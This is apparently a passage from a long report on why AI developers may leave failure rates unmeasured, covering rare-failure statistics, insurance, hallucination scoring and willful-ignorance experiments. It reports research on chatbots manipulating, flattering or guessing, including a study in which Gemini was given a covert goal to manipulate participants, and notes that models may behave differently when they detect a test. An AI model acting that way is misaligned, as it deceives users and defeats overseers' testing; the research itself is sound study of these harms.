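If buyers in the example with five developers always assumed that a silent developer had an average model, they would pay $70 to any developer that stayed silent. The developers with rates of 8% and 10% would then stay silent and earn $10 and $20 more than their models were worth to buyers. Buyers need feedback to learn what silence means, which suggests that the theory fits some AI customers better than others. A company that checks thousands of a model's answers against its own records will learn what the developer's silence meant, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never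 find out that the advice was wrong.

Talking about risks might also put customers off, even when the figures are good. Fortune (2026) draws this lesson for Dario Amodei from the airlines, which avoided showing mountains, night flights or large bodies of water in advertisements in case people thought of crashes. Pan Am did advertise its safety in the 1980s, amid hijacking and bomb threats. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and according to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, this convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe". If AI customers react the same way, a developer with a good failure rate may not want to advertise it, in which case unraveling never starts. But this is a reason not to publish the rate rather than a reason not to measure it, and airlines that kept quiet about safety in their advertising still had to investigate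 their failures.

### Do customers and insurers ask for failure rates?

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that customers demand failure rates before they buy. Insurers would have good reason to demand them, because they pay for failures, but many refuse to cover AI at all. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients have not checked whether they are covered. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help a US market for AI insurance develop.

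Insurers can exclude AI without knowing how often a model fails, but they need some idea of the rate to set a premium for covering it. The available loss data give little help. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. The study counts failures but not uses, so it does not give a failure rate. Developers could supply one, and insurers might eventually insist on it. Customers whose insurance excludes AI may also ask for it, since they have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes.

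### Whose losses count

The view that developers gain by measuring is most convincing when the customer can see the failure and is harmed by it. If an AI model writes code that doesn't run or invents figures in a sales report, the customer notices and may switch to a competitor, so developers have good reason to measure such errors.

Developers have less reason to measure failures that hurt someone other than the buyer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the market, reputation and the law push AI companies towards safety, but apparently more weakly than they push other companies. One of their examples is software that predicts whether people accused of crimes will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Bias in this software harms the accused, who didn't choose it, more than the authorities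 that bought it. A buyer that loses nothing from a failure has no reason to think less of a developer that says nothing about it. Some buyers may even benefit, as when a retailer uses a chatbot that manipulates shoppers into spending more.

The incentive can reverse when users like the behaviour that harms them, as the ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest they sometimes do. If users enjoy a chatbot's sycophancy, the developer may lose no business by leaving it in place, and fixing it could drive users to a chatbot that still flatters them.

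## The view that the gaps come from difficulty and haste

In this view, a developer may have no figure for some failure because nobody there could produce a good one before the launch, rather than because the developer was avoiding the answer. Rare failures take enormous tests to detect, some harms can only be measured by experimenting on people, and the field ranks models on other measures. New models also come out so fast that a careful study may describe one that the developer has already replaced.

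Outsiders who have nothing to fear from the results also have trouble finding figures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track models' fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. But outsiders depend partly on what developers publish, so the same shortage would exist if developers were avoiding the tests.

### How many clean tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

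Suppose a model passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

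After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a model with a rate just below 1 in 10,000 could still fail almost 100,000 times in a billion conversations. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so one failure in 30,000 tests rules out only rates above about 1 in 6,300. The tests must also be independent, because a developer may learn little more from thirty rewordings of a prompt than from the original.

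Developers also have to grade the 30,000 answers, and they usually use another AI model to do it. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will raise about 300 false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 answers will contain only about three real failures.

The calculation holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will write. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's answers vary greatly with the prompt and the context. Other companies also build products on the developer's model, and these products may lack the safeguards of the developer's own chatbot. A developer could run 30,000 tests on its chatbot without a failure and learn little about a companion app that uses the same model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a large, realistic test could give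 the wrong rate.

### Why manipulation is harder to measure than hallucination

A grader can check whether a model has hallucinated by comparing its answer with the facts, but to check whether a model has manipulated someone, researchers need a definition of manipulation, human participants, a comparison group and a way to follow up with people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, illustrates the difficulty. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tries and fails to frighten someone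 into buying a harmless supplement has attempted manipulation under the study's definition but probably hasn't broken the EU rule.

People disagree about what counts as manipulative, even with written definitions and examples. The researchers used an AI grader to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false urgency and making users doubt their own perception. The grader was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases. When experts reviewed a small sample of these cases, they agreed with ordinary raters no more often than chance.

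In the experiment, participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided a hypothetical investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. About a third then read a set of cards slanted towards one option. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. It was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques with half of these participants, and not to deceive the other half or invent information. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

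The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who had started out against the option that the cards or the model favoured.

| Topic | Read slanted cards | Chatted with a model told to persuade | Chatted with a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, 35% of people switched sides without any AI, and without the cards as a comparison, researchers would have credited those changes to the model. On health, the model told only to persuade did slightly worse than the cards, though the difference could be due to chance. The manipulative model also affected behaviour in finance, where 62% of those who talked to it staked some of a bonus on their choice, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

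These figures still don't isolate manipulation, because they count everyone who changed their mind, including people who had good reasons to. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, the conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details. They also cite a 2025 study in Science by Hackenburg and others, which found that AI models persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of facts.

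The study gives reason to distrust counting manipulative cues in transcripts as a shortcut, because a model that uses more of them does not necessarily change more minds. In the public policy conversations, the grader found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. People switched sides about equally often in both groups. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with people changing their minds less.

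The study also could not show whether the effects lasted. Participants answered the final questions in the same session, and the researchers then told them that the funds, supplements and charities were invented, so any later survey would have measured corrected beliefs. The researchers did not test companionship, romance or mental health, where a chatbot might influence someone over months. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one country holds elsewhere.

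In both AI groups, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, so the human experiment doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people who ask it for help. In Google DeepMind's announcement, King (2026) describes the work as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world" and presents the danger as misuse of AI. A finding about misuse is probably less awkward for a developer than a finding that its product manipulates ordinary customers. But starting with misuse also makes scientific sense, because a model told to manipulate will produce enough cases to study.

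### Tests that reward guessing

Even where failures are easy to count, researchers may focus on other measures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up because the most influential tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than saying "I don't know".

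Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should instead cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. Giving the answer now earns, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is more than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three points, and 90% requires nine.

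Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, so it beats an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance and scores 60. If each wrong answer loses three points, the model that guesses scores −20 on average, while the one that admits ignorance still scores 60.

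Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, tested a simple fix on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. On a scale where a wrong answer loses one point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 14%. A team choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have rejected the fix, even though it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

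The theory also explains why some hallucination occurs without carelessness. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, then refine it. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the text contained no errors, the unrefined model would tend to get facts wrong if it had seen them only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the unrefined model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

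Some testers now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cites Kalai and colleagues and introduces a benchmark that scores wrong answers below abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, publishes a net score for the benchmark from −100 to 100, on which a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. The benchmark also counts towards the company's overall index. Version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on the benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. A developer that wants a high ranking therefore has some reason to reduce hallucination, but more reason to raise accuracy.

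Other researchers have found that models often do not respond sensibly to a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often the models abstained, so they were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as penalties rose, models' stated confidence stayed about the same and remained about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but the models still failed to abstain when they should have. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose, but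 with penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

These results cast doubt on how easily new scoring rules would fix hallucination, but they don't undermine the point that accuracy tests reward guessing. That incentive helps explain why developers might tolerate a high hallucination rate. It is a weaker explanation for why they wouldn't know the rate, because anyone who runs a test of factual questions and records wrong answers separately from abstentions has a hallucination rate for that test. Developers also choose which scores to use when comparing versions of their own models, so they can't blame public rankings entirely.

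OpenAI's announcement of *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT hallucinates too. This willingness to publicise the problem is some evidence against a general fear of bad news, but as Henderson and colleagues argued, general knowledge of a problem carries little legal risk.

### Other priorities and short schedules

To look for gaps in published research, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five leading companies and six US universities. They classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability papers. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or hallucination. Strauss and colleagues blame companies' economic and reputational incentives to play down the risks of products they sell.

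The figure for the universities was only 6%, though, and universities don't have a chatbot business to protect. The similar figures suggest that much of the neglect has shared causes, such as difficulty and academic fashion. But the two groups could neglect the same subjects for different reasons, because most academics lack the companies' access to users' conversations and reports of safety incidents. The count also excludes system cards and unpublished work, so it would miss a company that measured a failure rate and kept it to itself.

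Short release schedules make careful measurement even harder. If a developer releases a new version every two months and follows users for six months, three newer versions will be out by the time it has results. Google reported some manipulation results when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the detailed results, including how often the model used manipulative cues, came out four months later. Haste can also affect failures that are easier to notice, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

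If a developer skips a $200,000 test because it would delay a launch worth millions, its ignorance is rational rather than strategic, since it isn't avoiding knowledge to escape blame.

### Why there is often no rough estimate either

Difficulty is a good explanation for the lack of a precise failure rate, but a poor one for the lack of a rough estimate. Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 10,000 real conversations, has an AI grader flag suspicious ones, and asks staff to read those. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would give them about 100 extra to read, which is a few days' work. If they confirm ten failures, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 500,000 to 1.8 million failures in a billion conversations. The true number could be higher, because the grader will miss some. But the developer would know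 that it had a problem of this size and could decide whether to pay for a better study. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with Claude's conversations.

Rough estimates are also possible before release. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their public policy test with another AI model playing the user. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was told only to persuade. Both figures are more than double those from conversations with real people, so the simulation estimated the exact rates poorly, but it ranked the two conditions correctly. In simulated conversations where Gemini was told only to help the user reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. This is a crude answer, obtained without human participants, to the question that the human experiment left open.

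Outsiders can produce useful estimates too. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A difference this large is informative even if the exact rates are wrong. The test measures compliance with harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about whether a model manipulates users on its own initiative.

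A developer might reply that a bad estimate is worse than none. This concern is reasonable for manipulation, because experts and ordinary raters disagree on borderline cases and a single figure could give false confidence. The developer could address it by giving two figures, one for clear cases only and one that also includes borderline cases. If its real worry is that a plaintiff will quote the higher figure in court, it is avoiding blame, even if manipulation is hard to measure.

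Developers also partly control how difficult measurement is. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that reached Claude through its programming interface. There can be good reasons for such a limit, since business customers may demand confidentiality. Deleting conversations quickly also protects users. But a company can count failures in a sample before deleting it, and keep only the totals. A company that deletes everything without counting can later say truthfully that it has no data.

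Funding matters in the same way, because a test stays immature until somebody pays to develop it. Google DeepMind has published its testing protocols and related materials, so other developers no longer have to design a manipulation study from scratch, though they would still have to recruit participants and adapt the experiment to their own products. If difficulty held them back, more of them should start to report similar results, and that explanation becomes weaker the longer they don't.

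## Do people avoid information to escape blame? Evidence from experiments

The argument that developers gain by not measuring their models' failure rates assumes that people will turn down even free information if it could expose them to blame. Since 2007, economists and psychologists have tested this assumption on thousands of people. Most of their experiments are variations on one game, in which a person can take an extra dollar without finding out whether doing so costs someone else four dollars.

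### A free button that many people don't click

Dana, Weber and Kuang published the original experiment in 2007. One participant, the decider, chose between two options for themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the decider $6 and option B paid $5. In one version, the partner got $1 from A and $5 from B, so the decider could give up $1 to get the partner $4 more. When deciders could see the partner's payoffs, 74% chose B.

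Other deciders knew their own payoffs but not their partner's. There was a 50% chance that the partner's payoffs were the other way round, which would make A better for both. Deciders could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't click. Among those whose interests actually conflicted with their partner's, only 37% chose the fair option. In this group, 75% of those who clicked gave up the dollar, and none of those who didn't click did.

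These deciders were in much the same position as the developer in the worked example when the test was free. Clicking was free too, but there was a 50% chance of bad news, after which the decider had to give up $1 or knowingly take it at someone else's expense. But the developer feared lawsuits, whereas nobody could sue the deciders, so the only blame they could escape was blame from themselves or the experimenters.

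The original experiment was small, with 32 deciders who had the button and 19 who saw the payoffs from the start. Clicking also took a little effort, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these alternative explanations. They gave each decider two folders, one with the partner's payoffs and one without, so that both choices took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even they could not tell who had chosen what.

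Of the deciders who had this choice, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the game with a conflict, the share who chose fairly fell from 78% when payoffs were known to 22% when deciders could stay ignorant. The deciders were therefore not just trying to look good to the experimenters. But this experiment had only 54 participants, half of them deciders. Also, most deciders who looked and found a conflict took the $6 anyway.

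Larger samples have since confirmed the pattern, with a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by team members Vu and Leib, reports rates of altruistic choice of 55% when people knew the consequences and 39% when they could avoid finding out.

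Vu and Leib also looked for signs that people avoid the information on purpose. If people skipped the button at random, those who clicked should behave like people whom the experimenters told the payoffs. Instead, those who clicked were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically, so generous people were evidently more likely to want the information.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people ignorance affects. Out of 100 people, 55 would choose fairly if told the payoffs. When they can choose whether to look, 60 do, and about 62% of those, or 37 people, choose fairly. If looking doesn't itself change how people behave, the other 18 or so who would have chosen fairly are among the 40 who didn't look. We can't tell from this calculation whether those 18 wanted an excuse or weren't paying attention.

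The result has continued to replicate, though not everywhere. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) found that about two-thirds of participants avoided learning what their choice did to their partner. Selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points when the partner supported the opposing party, and by about 32 when the partner supported their own. One reading is that people find an excuse most useful when they would otherwise feel most obliged to be generous.

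*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Zachary Grossman and Hua, 2025) compares 14 published studies that used the game. The share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. The paper also lists null results, including some from Norway and from experiments on donations and trust. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change how many people look at the information.

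### Excuse, default or inattention?

The usual explanation is self-image. People judge what kind of person they are partly by what they do. Someone who takes $6 after learning that it hurts their partner has clear evidence of being selfish, while someone who never looked can believe they would have been generous if they had known. Grossman and van der Weele tested this account with the game in 2017 and found that people who are neither firmly generous nor firmly selfish are the most likely to use ignorance this way. Firmly generous people want to know whether their choice would hurt their partner, and firmly selfish people have less need of an excuse.

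Grossman and Hua also cite experiments in which some people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. Laziness cannot easily explain this.

Many people, however, simply accept the default. In a 2014 experiment, Grossman varied whether deciders would stay ignorant of the payoffs unless they asked to see them, had to choose whether to see them, or would see them unless they opted out. Ignorance fell sharply at each step. Self-image could still be a motive, because an excuse such as "I didn't think to look" works only for someone who didn't have to decide. People also readily overrode the default when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish.

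The strongest challenge to the self-image account is Exley and Kessler's *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023). Earlier researchers often estimated how much self-image matters by taking the share of people who avoid learning the payoffs and subtracting the share who are selfish when they know them. In the original experiment, this gives 44% minus 26%, or 18 percentage points. But some of the people who avoided the information may have been confused or in a hurry, and then happy to take the larger payment.

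Exley and Kessler therefore added a version in which the decider's payoff went to a third person. These deciders gained nothing from either option, so they had no selfish choice to excuse, and any who still skipped the information must have had another reason. Across six studies with 6,421 participants, the difference between the two versions was less than half of what the older method implied. Self-image mattered in every study, but much of the ignorance had other causes, possibly including laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of choosing between two people's interests.

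The newest test, reported by tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same 878 online workers make different kinds of decisions in four rounds over ten days. For each kind, they chose once with all the payoffs visible and once with some of them hidden behind a button.

| Decision | Skipped the information | Change in choices when they could skip it | Plausible reasons to skip it |
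|---|---|---|---|
| Money for oneself or a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points more selfish | Excuse, dislike of trade-offs, inattention |
| A fair or an efficient split between two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points more efficient | Dislike of trade-offs, inattention |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points more likely to pick the worse option | Inattention |

People skipped the information almost as often when their own money wasn't at stake. Subtracting the second row from the first, as Exley and Kessler do, leaves about 2 points, or 9% of the ignorance in the first row, that only excuse-seeking could explain.

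The subtraction probably gives too low a figure, because it counts everyone who skipped in the second row as someone who would have skipped in the first for the same reason. Some people skipped only when choosing between a fair and an efficient split, and they were unusually generous. Perhaps they found both options defensible and preferred to leave the result to chance.

Tho Pesch and colleagues followed individuals, so they could instead count people who skipped the information only when their own money was at stake. These people accounted for 41% of the ignorance in the first row. About half of them were fair when they could see the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid seeing them, which is the clearest sign of an excuse. Counting only that half lowers the share to 21%. Another 33% of the ignorance came from people who skipped the information in every kind of decision, probably through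 inattention or lack of interest, and 19% came from people who skipped it whenever there was a trade-off.

The exact shares depend on the design, and participants skipped less often in later rounds. But the estimates range from 9% to 41%, so by these estimates most of the ignorance has other causes. This gives some support to the view that difficulty and haste explain the gaps in developers' records. Grossman and Hua also report that time pressure increases ignorance, and attribute this to people becoming more self-serving as well as falling back on defaults. A short release schedule might therefore leave developers too little time for a test and also make an excuse for skipping it more attractive.

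### Declining to see how an AI decides

An experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, put participants in a position closer to that of an AI company. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and helped decide who got a real loan of $10,000. An AI system had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see its prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of it. The explanation might show that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being white.

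About 80% of participants looked at the prediction but only about 45% looked at the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Chan paid some participants a fixed $0.50 bonus and others a $1 bonus only if the borrower repaid the loan. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. The difference in how often the two groups looked at explanations almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so participants whose bonus depended on repayment were probably avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

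*Preference for explainable AI*, a summary on the website Altiorem, reports an 8.8-point (19.5%) increase in avoidance. This implies that about 45% of participants with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of those paid for repayment. The financial incentive therefore accounts for about one in six of those who skipped it in the second group. As in the simpler game, many people didn't look even when they had no money at stake.

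Avoiding the explanation could also affect who got the loan. When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split. A developer is in a similar position if it would rather not find a flaw because it would feel obliged to pay for the fix.

A second experiment by Chan suggests that people may skip information simply because they don't see its value. Participants saw a loan that an AI had rated as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap explained the rating. They were then told that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the answer more useful, because if the AI had penalised the gap, they would know to discount its rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell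 by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan explained this reasoning to them. Product managers could likewise turn down a useful test because they don't see how it would change their decisions.

### Does ignorance reduce punishment?

A company's self-image matters less to it than how other people treat it. Bartling, Engl and Weber tested in 2014 whether deliberate ignorance deflects punishment, and Grossman and Hua cite the result as evidence that ignorance can still protect people from blame. Exley and Kessler cite earlier findings that people judge a selfish choice more harshly when the person making it knew its effects than when that person had avoided finding out. In the worked example's terms, the penalty for not knowing was lower than the penalty for knowing, which the argument for strategic ignorance requires.

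Chan's results point the other way. According to Altiorem, participants could penalize people who had accepted the AI's biased recommendations for a bonus. The penalties averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the rating. If that pattern held for companies, a developer that chose not to measure its model's failure rates might face more anger than one that measured them and released the model anyway.

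Perhaps people are more forgiving of someone who doesn't look up a stranger's payoff than of someone who declines to check a loan decision for racism. Most people know that racial discrimination in lending is wrong and that lenders should check for it, so "I didn't think to look" is a poor excuse. If so, ignorance would best protect an AI developer from blame for harms that few people have heard of, and would protect it less as a harm became well known. In both cases, punishment also depends on outsiders finding out that someone chose not to look, which is easier in a laboratory than in a company. Judges and juries have their own rules for deliberate ignorance, and the public's instincts are only a rough guide to those rules.

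### From one person to a company

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, and a company might behave differently.

Companies and participants in experiments have different motives for avoiding information. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, complain that researchers never properly specified the theory behind the moral wiggle room game, and distinguish three mechanisms that earlier work had conflated. People may expect others to think badly of them, they may believe that social norms are looser when the facts are unclear, or they may want to avoid guilt. Employees can feel guilty about what a chatbot does to its users, but a company's losses come from lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. Exley and Kessler's participants had no lawsuits to fear, so their low estimate for image concerns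 doesn't show that companies rarely avoid information, nor does a high estimate show that they often do.

Companies also have much more money at stake. Exley and Kessler got similar results when they raised the payoffs tenfold, from $0.60 to $6, but that is still far less than the cost of delaying a product. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022), an experiment on climate protection, found that being able to avoid information made people more selfish mainly when the differences in payoffs were small. When more money is at stake, people may choose the selfish option even when they know the consequences. A developer that would ship a flawed model whatever a test found doesn't need to avoid the test to make that decision, though it may still want no record of the result.

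Workplace norms could matter too. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) found no sign that people who could take bribes used ignorance as an excuse. It points out that in some settings, taking the largest bribe may not seem a serious breach of the rules, so people have less need of an excuse. If everyone at a company thinks it acceptable to ship a model with known flaws, they may be willing to measure those flaws.

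Some of the laboratory evidence carries over more easily. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper to get and when being fair costs less, and that they are more tempted to stay ignorant when their selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. A developer in the worked example responds in the same direction to the cost of the test, the cost of the fix and the chance of a flaw. The experiments support the direction of these effects better than they support any particular figure for how many companies avoid tests.

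### How a company divides the decision

In most of these experiments, one person decides whether to look. In a company, whether anyone looks depends on who can start a test and who can stop it. Suppose that five employees decide independently whether to support testing how often a chatbot makes a suicidal user worse, and that each has a 40% chance of preferring not to know. If any of them can run the test alone, the chance that it happens is 1 minus 0.4 to the power of 5, or about 99%. If all five must approve it, the chance is 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 8%.

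The example shows why we can infer little about a company from an average person's reluctance, although real decisions are not independent because colleagues influence each other. A research team with its own budget and access to conversations could measure the failure rate even if most executives would prefer not to know. A rule that legal, product and communications staff must all approve sensitive research would give each of them a chance to block it.

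Sharing a decision can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. Dana, Weber and Kuang ran another version of their game in which several deciders chose together, and the partner got the fair payment if at least one of them chose it. People chose more selfishly than when they decided alone. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues argue that this was probably due to diffusion of responsibility and had little to do with hiding information. When any of five people could have ordered a safety test, each can tell themselves it was someone else's job.

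Lawyers and budgets can strengthen avoidance further. A company's lawyers can estimate what a document would cost in court and advise staff not to create it, whereas a student in an experiment has to guess how bad they would feel after clicking the button. A test also won't happen unless somebody proposes it, pays for it and gets access to the data, so executives can avoid one without forbidding it. Companies therefore stay ignorant by default of any harm that no team has the job of measuring. Grossman's experiment on defaults suggests that more companies would test for such harms if a named executive had to choose between running the test and signing a decision not to.

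Other features of companies make ignorance harder to keep up. Staff may leak what they know, and rivals can test the product. A developer may also face questions about a missing test for years, whereas a student's choice ends with the experiment.

The laboratory evidence on exposure is mixed. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which the possibility that a third party would reveal the facts or punish the decider changed how many people stayed ignorant, even when exposure was uncertain. In another experiment, informers did not always deter people from avoiding information. Whistleblowers may therefore discourage some avoidance without ending it, particularly if managers think a leak is unlikely.

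### What a convincing field experiment would look like

Researchers have also studied avoidance outside the laboratory, but the field studies that Grossman and Hua cite cover topics such as the refugee crisis, recycling, air conditioning and meat. A field experiment on companies would have to vary the risk of knowing a failure rate while keeping the difficulty and cost of measuring it the same.

Researchers could offer companies with customer chatbots a free test of how often the chatbot harms users. They would offer half of the companies, chosen at random, the results through their outside lawyers, in a way designed to make them hard for an opponent in court to obtain. They would offer the other half an ordinary business report. The researchers would do the same work for both groups and would not publish any individual company's results. Fewer companies should accept the ordinary report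 if they fear creating evidence, but the two groups should accept at about the same rate if companies skip tests because of difficulty or haste.

The researchers would need roughly 390 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 50%, about the size of the effect in Chan's experiment. They could also offer some companies a test for ordinary factual errors and others a test for harm to users in crisis. If companies refuse tests because they fear blame, the arrangement with the lawyers should affect acceptance more for the second test.

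If the experiment's test found that a chatbot was encouraging suicide, the researchers could not ethically keep quiet, so they would have to tell every company in advance which results they would report. This warning would put off some companies in both groups and make the arrangement with the lawyers less protective. Some companies might also accept the test without using the results, so the researchers would need to follow up to see who opened them, who fixed the chatbot, and who left the report with the lawyers.

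There are also too few leading AI developers to divide into groups of 390. The companies in the experiment would mostly be customers that build chatbots on other companies' models, with smaller legal departments and less to lose. For the largest developers, the best substitute might be a court ruling that suddenly made internal test results easier or harder for plaintiffs to obtain. Researchers could compare how much developers tested before and after it, both for harms that could get them sued and for ordinary errors. They would need access to the developers' internal records to tell whether a developer had skipped a test or just not disclosed the results.

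## Does ignorance protect a company in court?

In US courts, ignorance is a poor defence against a claim of carelessness but a better one against a claim that requires proof that the company knew. Even then, it protects the company less if the plaintiffs can show that the ignorance was deliberate.

### How courts define willful blindness

The doctrine of willful blindness comes from criminal law, where prosecutors often have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly. In a leading case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know about the drugs, though there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him anyway if his ignorance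 was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a drug courier's conviction. Browning, writing for the majority, reasoned that deliberate ignorance deserves as much blame as knowledge, and that people commonly say they know things they are not quite certain of. He also argued that if the law required certainty, couriers would avoid checking what they carried.

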